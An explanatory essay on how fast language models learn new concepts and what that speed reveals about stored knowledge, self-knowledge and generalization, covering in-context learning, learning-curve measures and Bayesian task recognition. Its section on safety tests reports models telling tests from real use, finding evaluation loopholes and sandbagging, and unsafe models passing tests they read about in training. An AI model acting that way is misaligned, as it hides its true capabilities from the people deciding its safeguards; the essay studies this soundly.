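# Learning speed on novel concepts as evidence of latent knowledge, self-modelling and generalization in language models

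## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Learning speed here means how little experience a language model needs to reach a given level of performance on something new. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most tests measure only what a model can do at one moment, so two models can get the same score but learn at different speeds. Suppose both are given examples of a newly invented rule, that a string of letters is a "dax" if its last letter comes earlier in the alphabet than its first. One model might sort new strings correctly after two examples, while the other needs fifty.

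The quicker model may be the better learner in general. Or its training may have contained many puzzles about alphabetical order, so that the two examples only had to show which one this was. If the rule had concerned the model's own behaviour, such as which questions it answers at length, the quicker model might also have had some information about itself that the slower one lacked. These explanations have different implications, and we can't choose between them just from knowing that one model needed two examples and the other fifty.

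The original test could not have revealed the gap because it was a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions that measures what a model can do now but not how it improves. *EvaLearn* (2025), a test that ByteDance and two Chinese universities built to measure improvement, attributes this limitation to the usual format. Testers put each question to the model separately and average the results, so the model can't use what it learned from one question to answer the next. A learning curve instead plots performance against the amount of experience.

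### Where a model can learn

Most current language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers run an enormous body of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and changes the weights further by training the same network on a smaller, chosen set of material. Developers may give the network examples to imitate, or reward good outputs and penalize bad ones.

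After training, people use the model by giving it a prompt, which is an input such as a question, a document or a list of examples. The model reads the prompt as tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word. Its weights stay fixed, but it can still get better at a task within a single prompt by using the material there. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists ten invented words with their meanings, the model will usually use them correctly a few lines later.

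Researchers define in-context learning differently. The term goes back to Brown and colleagues in 2020, who, as *Nested Learning* (2025) restates it, meant using knowledge from pretraining to work out and perform a new task from the context alone. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) instead stresses novelty, since a model can pick up patterns from a prompt even when they were absent from its training. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) has the broadest definition, which covers any case in which earlier text makes later text easier to predict, including matching a pronoun with the person it refers to. The difference matters here because, if the definition includes using pretraining knowledge, quick in-context learning is partly a measure of what the model learned in pretraining.

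"Weights unchanged" means that the stored weights stay the same. Dherin and colleagues show mathematically that, for a standard processing block in a transformer (the design behind most current models), reading a prompt has the same effect as a small temporary change to some of the block's weights. The next user still starts from the same model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model that the next user gets.

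A model can learn slowly in pretraining but much faster from its prompt. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) compares pretraining with a human childhood. By a generous estimate, a person is exposed to 1.4 billion tokens of language in ten years, and pretraining is many orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Adaptation within the prompt is much more efficient than pretraining, though still well short of the human rate. So a claim that a model "learns fast" means little without the route and the unit, which may be examples or tokens in a prompt, training steps, or actions in a game.

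Anyone making a claim about learning speed also has to specify what was new. A novel concept is a word, rule, language or environment that, so far as anyone can check, was not in the model's training data. Checking is hard because the training data comes from across the internet and developers often disclose little about it. Contamination is the presence of test material, or a close variant of it, in the training data, and it makes scores too high. A milder form of the problem is that examples in a prompt may let a model pick out a task it already knew from training (task recognition) instead of teaching it a mapping it did not know (task learning). In both cases, an observer sees the model improve after a few examples.

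### Stored knowledge and unwritten reasoning

Latent knowledge is information stored in a model that ordinary questions fail to bring out. Before anyone can look for it, there has to be some agreed sense in which a model knows a fact at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose one that a computer can calculate. Take a question with a single right answer, add a list of plausible wrong ones, and let some scoring method assign a number to each candidate. The model's knowledge of that fact, relative to that method, is

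K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs).

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the wrong candidates are London, Rome, Madrid and New York. If the method ranks Paris above all of them except London, K is 3/4. The full definition averages this over different phrasings of the question.

The definition is useful for comparing scoring methods. An external method can use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, while an internal method can also use the model's intermediate computations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal method gives a higher K, averaged over a set of facts, than every external method does, by a margin too large to be noise.

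*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses a criterion that is easier to apply. It counts a fact as latent knowledge if the model gives the right answer at least once when asked the same question fifty times with some randomness switched on. The two definitions can classify the same fact differently. A model might rank the right answer first internally and still never produce it in fifty tries, while a lucky guess would pass the fifty-try criterion wherever there are few plausible answers. Neither definition involves learning. A test based on learning would look for savings, a reduction in the effort needed to relearn something compared with learning it for the first time.

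A model can also combine facts it learned in training without writing out the steps. This is called out-of-context reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion from facts absorbed in training when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model might write that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the 1989 prize, and then give his name. But it may also answer "Camilo José Cela" at once, with no intermediate text. In that case, it presumably combined the two facts in the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into the next token.

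Evans also counts a second kind, in which the relevant facts are scattered across many training documents and the model can afterwards describe the pattern that connects them. He admits that, for both kinds, researchers often can't be sure whether the model reasoned or had memorised the answer. The best they can do is pick questions, like the one about Swift, that people are unlikely to have asked and answered online.

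### What a model holds about itself

Some of the facts a model learns in training are about models. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the strictest definition. The model must have detailed technical knowledge of how developers train, test and deploy models like it, and it must be able to recognise which of these stages it is in. Its knowledge must also be self-locating, meaning that the model knows the facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates this last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He now knows this fact about Brad Pitt, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be the man in the story.

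In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans explains situational awareness in simpler terms. A model such as GPT-4 inside ChatGPT would need to know that it is GPT-4, that it is in a web application talking to a user in real time, and how to use both facts to do its task better. None of this requires consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a skill that models can have to different degrees and that shows in their behaviour, and warns against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

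A self-model is narrower in subject, consisting of information that a model holds about its own behaviour or internal workings. This information can come from ordinary sources; for example, a model that correctly names its maker probably got the name from its fine-tuning data or its prompt. A more interesting possibility is privileged access, which means that the model can describe itself better than an outsider with the same data could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which people notice in themselves without having to watch their own behaviour.

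*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a comparison that an experimenter can run. It counts a model as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if the model reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. For example, a model might say "I am bad at three-digit multiplication". An outsider could infer this from the training data if it included plenty of negative feedback on such problems, but if it included none, introspection is a possible explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds this definition too weak, because a model could meet it by drawing inferences from its own outputs, and would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states. That seems the right use of the word, though behaviour alone can hardly show that a model has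 such access.

### Three inferences from fast learning

The case for treating learning speed as general skill comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill by itself proves little, because a developer can "buy" it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a table that stores past situations and looks up the nearest match for each new one. With enough data, it could master any video game but would hardly generalise at all. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. *On a measure of intelligence*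 (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to this but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it, which is all the inference from learning speed requires.

Others take fast learning as a sign that the model already had the knowledge. A similar idea appears in the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that later training mostly selects a style of answering. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that some interpreters of the hypothesis expect a model that already contains what a task requires to reach its best performance after very little adaptation. They are predicting fast learning from stored knowledge. The reverse inference, from fast learning to stored knowledge, works only if other causes of fast learning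 have been ruled out.

The third inference is that a model which learns quickly about itself, or about its situation, already had some of that information. If a model needs fewer examples to predict its own answers than another model needs to predict them, privileged access would explain the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the underlying hypothesis that, with suitable prompting or training, a model can draw on internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. This hypothesis is contested, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) covers both the positive findings and sceptical work suggesting that apparent self-knowledge may need no inner access.

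### The prior and the update

All three inferences are difficult because how fast a model learns depends on both its prior, meaning what it favours before it sees any evidence about the task, and how much it extracts from each new piece of evidence.

Some arithmetic on the opening example shows how completely the two can trade places. Suppose that learning means striking out candidate rules until one is left, and that each example eliminates half of those remaining. A model that starts with four candidates finishes after two examples. A model that needs fifty must have started with about a quadrillion. On this account both learn equally well from evidence and the whole difference lies in the prior. Now suppose instead that both start with the same four candidates, and that the slower model takes so little from each example that it eliminates under 3 per cent of what remains. It also finishes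 after about fifty. The observations are identical and the explanation is the opposite one. (Real models do not keep lists of rules, but a Bayesian treatment with probabilities has the same ambiguity.)

The same problem arises with languages. *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that how readily a model adapts to a new language depends both on the text available for adaptation and on how much of that language was already in the pretraining data.

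General skill and stored knowledge are therefore competing explanations for fast learning. A researcher has to show that the prior accounts for little of the speed before crediting skill, or for most of it before crediting stored knowledge. A fast learning curve without a control supports neither explanation.

The right control depends on the claim. A claim about general skill needs tasks that are new to every system being compared, and systems with similar starting knowledge. A claim about stored knowledge needs two models that differ, as far as possible, only in their exposure to the material. *Lost but not erased* (2026) gives a good example, using speech models that switch from one language to another. If such a model relearns its first language quickly, that might only be because having learned any earlier language helps. The study therefore compares it with a model that switched to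 the same second language from a different first language. A claim about self-knowledge needs an outsider with the same data, and we have to assume that the outsider is no worse at learning from such data.

Even with good controls, the line between prior and update is blurred. Chollet wants to hold knowledge constant but not what he calls meta-learning priors, which are assumptions about how to learn, because those are what he is trying to measure. He concedes that the boundary between the two is partly subjective, because knowledge makes learning easier. The boundary is even harder to draw for language models, because pretraining gives them both their facts and their ability to learn from a prompt.

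### Why safety tests depend on the answer

Developers rely on tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A static benchmark can mislead in such a decision. Two models might both fail every question about a dangerous pathogen, even though one would need months of fine-tuning to answer them and the other only an afternoon. The second model would pose a greater risk, especially if the developer published the weights, since anyone could then fine-tune it and nobody could recall it. Gekhman and colleagues raise a related worry, that knowledge a model stores but does not express may surface unexpectedly.

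Situational awareness threatens the tests more directly. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. They use the word sandbagging for performance below a model's real ability, possibly to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. Berglund and colleagues describe the opposite case, which they call a silent failure, where an unsafe model gets a good safety score. The model passes on its first attempt, with no practice examples, because papers and code in its training data described how the test works.

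## How learning speed is measured

Researchers can reduce a learning curve to a number in several ways, and the measure they choose can determine which of two models counts as the faster learner. Suppose two models face the same four questions about a new rule, and each is shown the right answer to one question before it moves on to the next. Model A assigns the right answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99, while Model B assigns them 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.99. A static benchmark at the end would not show a difference between them. In the table, P(n) is the probability a model assigns to the right answer after n answered examples, so the four questions correspond to P(0) through P(3).

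| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | P(0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Slope | [P(3) − P(0)] ÷ 3 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Examples needed to reach 0.9 | smallest n with P(n) ≥ 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Area under the curve, as an average | [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] ÷ 4 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Code length | −log₂P(0) − log₂P(1) − log₂P(2) − log₂P(3) | 1.4 bits | 6.4 bits |

Model B learns faster by slope, and model A comes out ahead on everything else.

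### What the simpler measures leave out

The starting level reflects only the prior, because the model has not yet seen an example. Interpreting it requires comparing it with chance. If the questions have two possible answers, A's 0.5 is at chance and B favours the wrong answer. If there are ten possible answers, B is at chance and A's higher score reflects some existing knowledge. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train programs by rewarding successful actions, often report a related measure called the jumpstart. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the initial gain from having trained on a different task first, so calculating it requires subtracting the starting level of a learner without that training.

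B's slope is nearly twice A's mainly because B had more room to improve. A model that starts at 0.95 can't have a steep slope, however well it learns. The slope also depends on which part of the curve is measured. Between the first two questions, A gains 0.3 and B only 0.1, so a slope measured there would be steeper for A.

The amount of experience needed to reach a performance threshold is the most direct measure of learning speed, but it ignores the rest of the curve. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 makes A and B tie at three examples. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that time to threshold can reflect either mastery of a task or generalization to it, depending on the threshold. Precision is also limited by how often performance is tested. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) uses the first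 time average performance reaches the threshold, but tests its programs once before training and then after every 1 per cent of training. On a noisy curve, the first test to reach the threshold may do so by chance, and the next may fall below it.

Area under the curve depends on every point but not on their order, so a model that learned nothing and gave every right answer a probability of 0.81 would get the same area as model A.

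### Code length

Prequential code length is the total surprise, in bits, as a model predicts each answer before seeing it. ("Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential".) Its general formula is

code length = −Σ log₂ p(answer i, given question i and all earlier examples).

An answer adds one bit to the total if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, two bits if the probability was 1/4, and none if the model was certain of it.

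Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, explain the name with an example. Alice has a set of questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and Alice wants to send him the answers in as few bits as possible. They agree in advance on a model, its starting state and its training procedure. Alice sends the first answer in a plain code, and both train their copies of the model on it. The copies still make the same predictions, so Alice can send the next answer in a code that uses fewer bits for answers to which the model assigns high probability. They repeat the training and sending until Bob has all the answers. If the model learns from few examples, the messages soon become short.

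Measuring learning speed can expose differences that a final score misses. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) trained a small network to read grammatical labels, such as noun or verb, from a language model's internal state. It also ran a control task with arbitrary labels, which the network could only memorise. The network's final accuracy was higher on the arbitrary labels (96.3 per cent) than on the grammatical ones (93.7 per cent). But the arbitrary labels took 302,000 bits to encode and the grammatical ones only 173,000, which means the network learned the grammatical labels much faster.

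Yogatama and colleagues found a similar gap with the language model BERT. They trained one copy on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and another copy on related tasks first and then on SQuAD. The final scores were almost equal, 86.5 and 87.1 out of 100, while the code lengths were 102,400 and 31,700 bits. At least part of this difference came from the second copy's higher starting level, so the code lengths don't show that it learned SQuAD three times as fast. It already scored 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples. The first copy's answering layer was still untrained at that point, so the researchers counted its first 10,000 examples at a fixed rate.

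The same thing happens with models A and B. Their code lengths differ by 5.0 bits, and 2.3 of those bits come from the first question, before either model has learned anything. Code length adds the prior and the update into one total, and they can't be separated from that total afterwards. One remedy is to report the first question's code length separately.

An early deficit is also hard to make up. Suppose that after the fourth question A stays at 0.99 while B improves to 0.999. B would need about 380 more questions to match A's total bits, even though it would be the better model throughout. Yogatama and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. Code length also rises sharply when a model is confidently wrong. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.001 on a single question adds about ten bits, more than B's whole total, so a model can look slow because it is badly calibrated.

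### The length of the test

Both the area under the learning curve and the code length depend on how many training examples the experimenter uses. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) constructs a case where the ranking of two learners must change as that number grows. Each item is a string of zeros and ones, and the right answer depends on whether a hidden selection of positions contains an odd number of ones. One learner gets only a copy of the answer with random errors, which gives it an early lead but limits its accuracy. The other gets the raw string and overtakes the first, because it can identify the hidden positions exactly after about as many examples as the string has digits.

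Suppose there are 50 digits and the copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The first learner is right 90 per cent of the time throughout. The second guesses for about 50 examples and is always right after that. The first learner stays ahead for about 250 examples when measured by area, but for only a little over 100 when measured by code length. A researcher who stopped at 150 examples could therefore report either learner as faster from the same two curves, depending on the measure used.

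Whitney and colleagues also found such reversals in real data. They compared three ways of encoding images of handwritten digits for a small network to learn from. With 60 labelled images, the encoding from a model trained on the digits themselves had the shortest code length. With 31,936 images, its code length was more than twice that of an encoding from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

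Their remedy is to fix a target in advance. Let L(n) be a learner's average surprise on new items after n examples, and let ε be the level that counts as solving the task. They then count only the surplus,

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε),

or simply the number of examples at which L(n) first falls to ε. This prevents a verdict on too little data. With 60 images, their method reports only that every encoding needs more than 60. With the full set, the photograph encoding reached the target after 3,395 images and the raw pixels after 31,936, while the encoding that had led at 60 images still had not reached it. Someone still has to choose ε, though. In the example with the strings, the noisy copy wins immediately at any target accuracy up to 90 per cent and never reaches a higher one.

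### Training settings and material

In fine-tuning, measured learning speed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions. The training error fell abruptly at the start of each new pass through the questions, which suggested that the model had memorised them after one exposure. Howard and Whitaker then raised and lowered the learning rate during each pass. On the second pass, the error was very low on questions first shown at a high learning rate. It then rose on those first shown at a low rate, because the model had memorised them less well but was still overconfident.

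In one run, the training error fell very quickly, which looked like fast learning. But the error on questions held back from training rose, because the model had become overconfident without predicting any better. In a later run, the error on held-back questions rose again while accuracy on them kept improving, so whether the model appears to be learning depends on which of the two is measured. Prequential scoring tests the model on each example before training on it, which keeps memorisation from inflating the score, but only if no question appears twice.

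Comparing models at a single learning rate may favour whichever model that rate suits. Tuning the rate separately for each model is fairer, but tuning also uses data. Yogatama and colleagues chose settings for each new batch of examples using only the models' results on earlier batches.

The training data has an equally large effect. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, define speed as one divided by the number of training steps needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy. They trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. When they increased the contrast between red and blue, the generators learned colour faster, and when they increased the difference in size, they learned size faster. Learning speed therefore depends on both the model and the data, so two models' speeds can't be compared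 if one learned from a vivid example and the other from a subtle one.

### The unit of experience

Suppose two models reach the same accuracy at sorting complaint letters into a company's new categories. The first learns from eight examples in its prompt, each 500 tokens long including an explanation. The company fine-tunes the second on 40 examples without explanations, each 50 tokens long. The first model needed fewer examples, but it used 4,000 tokens against the second's 2,000. If fine-tuning took three passes through the data, the second model processed 6,000 tokens, more than the first. The first model needed no training steps. Which method is cheaper depends on how many letters follow, because the first model has to process its 4,000 tokens of examples again with each new letter, while the company pays for fine-tuning once.

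No single unit is correct. Labelled examples are the natural choice when experts have to write them, and actions are the natural choice when each one is slow or risky. Narvekar and colleagues list processor time, clock time, episodes and actions as possible units for the same threshold measure. Each unit omits some of the resources used in learning. For example, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, counts actions, so a model can compute for any length of time between moves without raising its count. Measures of relearning, such as savings and recovery rate, require the same choice of unit.

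### Chollet's discount for prior knowledge

The measures so far count experience and leave the prior alone. Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency tries to charge for both. For each task, a system's score is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each one.

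Chollet measures the last three quantities with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Suppose the shortest program that solves the task well enough is 1,000 bits long. If writing that program would take only 400 bits given the system's initial state, the system's priors are 0.6, because the initial state already supplies the other 600. Experience is the relevant new information the system gets at each training step, added up and divided by the same 1,000 bits. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's initial state with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. It is zero if that simplest program also passes the final test.

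A strong prior therefore lowers a system's score twice, by increasing the denominator and by reducing the generalization difficulty. A system that could do the task before training gets almost no credit for doing it afterwards. Repetition does not lower a fast learner's score. If one system absorbs everything useful in ten steps and another needs a hundred, Chollet counts only ten steps of experience for the first, even if it is trained for all hundred.

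Nobody can compute this for a large language model. There is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, even for simple systems. For a language model, computing the prior would also require finding the shortest program that turns billions or trillions of weights into a solution to one task. Researchers could examine the training data instead, but outsiders can seldom inspect it. Even with full access, a researcher would have to search much of the internet for every passage that makes the task easier, including passages that share no words with it.

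Another problem with the formula is that it counts information in the initial system whether or not the system can use it. The whole solution would count against a model that had stored it but could not retrieve it, so researchers would have to find latent knowledge before they could subtract it.

Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks they can all learn, by how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. His own test, ARC, follows part of this advice. Its coloured-grid puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each comes with about three worked examples. But the score is the share of puzzles solved, which is only one point on a learning curve. Chollet suggests improving the test by letting the test-taker request new examples until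 it is reliably right, and scoring it by the amount of feedback it needed.

### Comparing models with people

Deciding what to count as experience is hardest when models are compared with humans. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that models are far behind humans in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, and he puts the gap at close to a million to one. His figures give a ratio of 50,000 to one for a model trained on ten trillion tokens and 500,000 to one for a model trained on a hundred trillion. The higher estimate of human exposure mentioned earlier, 1.4 billion tokens in ten years, would shrink the gap by a factor of seven or more but still leave it very large.

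One objection is that people do not start from nothing either, because evolution served as their pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution could therefore have supplied good learning rules and goals, but hardly the equivalent of trained weights. Another objection is that children also learn from sight, hearing and touch, which might add the equivalent of tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that people born blind or deaf miss much of this data but are just as intelligent.

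A further objection is that brains are simply bigger, and bigger models need less data. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022. It predicts a model's average error at guessing the next token as

error = E + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. In a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the two fractions are of similar size. An infinitely large model would lose the first fraction altogether, so the second could nearly double without any increase in the error. With the published exponents, that cuts the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. This is a good argument against size as the whole explanation, so long as error at guessing the next token is the right yardstick. People are poor at that task, so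 matching a model's error on it is not what makes them efficient.

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), an online discussion that the user crescit_eundo started about the essay, one commenter rejects the comparison and says the direct equivalent of human learning is in-context learning. The commenter says a model can pick up a new programming language from a few samples in its prompt, or even one, but admits that the method is crude and that performance suffers in long prompts.

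The disagreement is partly about whether to count earlier training. Narvekar and colleagues describe two conventions for a learner that has already trained on something else. Weak transfer counts only the training on the new task, while strong transfer also counts the earlier training. Either convention is legitimate if it applies to both learners. Comparing a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with a car company's entire training data mixes the two. Patel avoids this by adding the teenager's previous 16 years of experience, and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude. With weak transfer for both learners, an experienced programmer and a pretrained model might each need only a few pages to start using a new programming language, and the gap could vanish.

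Patel's best argument is about training after pretraining. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have, while a person with a general education does not need a hundred teachers to learn one more skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice. Even if pretraining is comparable to evolution, this later training has to count as part of the model's learning.

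These figures, however, record how much data developers used, which may be much more than the models needed. Patel explains that developers have little reason to use less, since they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. To find the minimum, someone would have to train the same model on smaller and smaller amounts of data until it failed to reach a fixed level of skill. The comparison with in-context learning can instead understate the data needed, because it leaves out pretraining even when pretraining included what the prompt is supposed to teach.

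## Recognising a known task or learning a new one from examples

A model that improves after a few examples may only be identifying a familiar task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a mathematical theory of this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most likely next word, although its developers never trained it to learn from lists of examples. Biographies often give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a text, a model has to infer from the opening words what kind of document it is, and Xie and colleagues propose that it infers the task in a prompt the same way.

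### Shifting belief among known tasks

In this theory, every training document comes from one of many hidden tasks. Some tasks are common and others rare, and their frequencies become the model's prior. Given a prompt, the model averages the predictions that the different tasks would lead to, weighted by how probable each task now is:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt).

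The weights come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

p(task | prompt) = p(prompt | task) × p(task) ÷ p(prompt).

Here p(task) is the prior, and p(prompt | task) measures how well the task accounts for the examples. Each new example multiplies p(prompt | task) by another factor, so if one task fits every example slightly worse than another, its probability relative to the other shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

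Xie and colleagues prove that, as the examples accumulate, the right task comes to dominate the model's predictions, which become as good as they can be. This requires the right task to differ from all the others by enough to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, which jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as no biography would. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) shows that if the prompt fits two tasks equally well, some error remains however good the model is. For example, if every favourable film review in a prompt is also long, the examples don't determine whether the task is to detect praise or length.

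The proof by Xie and colleagues applies only with an unlimited number of examples. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a result for a finite number. They assume that the training text is a mixture of tasks, that each task's prior probability is above some minimum, and that every token is always possible. They also assume that consecutive passages are nearly independent, that the tasks are distinguishable, and that the right answer to a question is clearly more likely than the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, the weight on the wrong tasks shrinks exponentially as examples are added, and the number of examples needed depends only logarithmically on the prior.

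The result still holds when the answers in the prompt are randomly flipped, because the questions alone can reveal the task. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning "is more about identifying the task than about learning it". That conclusion follows partly from the assumptions, since both proofs cover only tasks that were in the training mixture. Wies and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to new tasks.

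### How the prior sets the speed

The theory has a simple consequence for learning speed. Evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of the right task. If each example carries b bits, then

odds after n examples = starting odds × 2^(b × n).

With two bits per example, each example multiplies the odds by four. A task with a prior of one in a thousand starts at odds of 1 to 999. Five examples multiply those odds by 1,024, which makes them about even. A task with a prior of one in a million needs ten examples, which multiply the odds by 1,048,576. The model learns equally well from each example in both cases. It needs twice as many examples for the second task only because that task was rarer in its training, so learning speed here measures the prior.

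Weaker evidence can cause the same delay. The table gives the probability of the right task in three cases.

| Examples seen | Prior 1 in 1,000, 2 bits each | Prior 1 in 1,000,000, 2 bits each | Prior 1 in 1,000, 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 51% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 51% | 51% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |

The last two cases tie at ten examples, but their curves have different shapes. A lower prior shifts the curve to the right without changing its steepness, while weaker evidence makes it rise more gradually. If the model does learn this way, a full learning curve can distinguish the prior from the update, which a single count of examples can't.

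Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to do this with real curves. For one right task and one alternative, their formula for the probability of the right answer after n examples is

p(n) = [P₊^(Kn+1) × ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) × ρ₋] ÷ [P₊^(Kn) × ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) × ρ₋].

The two priors are ρ₊ and ρ₋. P₊ is the probability of a correct answer under the right task, P₋ is the probability of a correct answer under the alternative, and K is how efficiently the model uses each example. Suppose P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.2, K is 1 and the right task has a prior of one in a thousand. Each example provides two bits of evidence, as in the first case in the table. The probability of a correct answer is 0.20 at the start, 0.50 after five examples and 0.80 after ten. Halving K gives the third case in the table.

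Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small models they trained on equal amounts of artificial text from five sources. They fitted it to the first 5 per cent of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was 4.9 per cent of the average value, against 6.2 per cent for the next best formula, a power law. All the formulas fitted complete curves about equally well. The estimated priors were roughly equal, as they should have been, and K was higher when each example was longer and so more informative.

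They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five sources. A little of this training changed the priors sharply but hardly affected what the models knew about each source. So a model can become slower on a task without having forgotten it. These estimates are convincing because the true priors were known. Nobody knows them for a large commercial model, and a good fit alone would not show that the model reasons in a Bayesian way, especially because K is a correction fitted to the data.

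*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off for "heavy-tailed" priors, which give more probability to unusual tasks. These priors help a model select the right task from a prompt, especially when the prompt differs from the training text, but the model generalises worse if training data is limited.

### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

If examples only help a model recognise a task, wrong answers in those examples should do little harm to its performance. Researchers tested this in 2022 and 2023 on models that are long out of date, but the experimental designs are still useful.

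In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts containing 16 correctly answered examples with prompts whose example answers were drawn at random from the permitted ones. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets that included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions, although they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Random answers lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

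Random answers are sometimes right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples whose answers were all wrong. In three of four settings, these kept 92 to 100 per cent of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10 per cent but was still better than with no examples.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models evidently used the examples to identify the kind of text and the allowed answers.

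Four examples already helped, and there was little further gain after eight. The learning curve had almost the same shape when the answers were random, so although it looks like fast learning, it can't have come from the models learning which answer went with which text.

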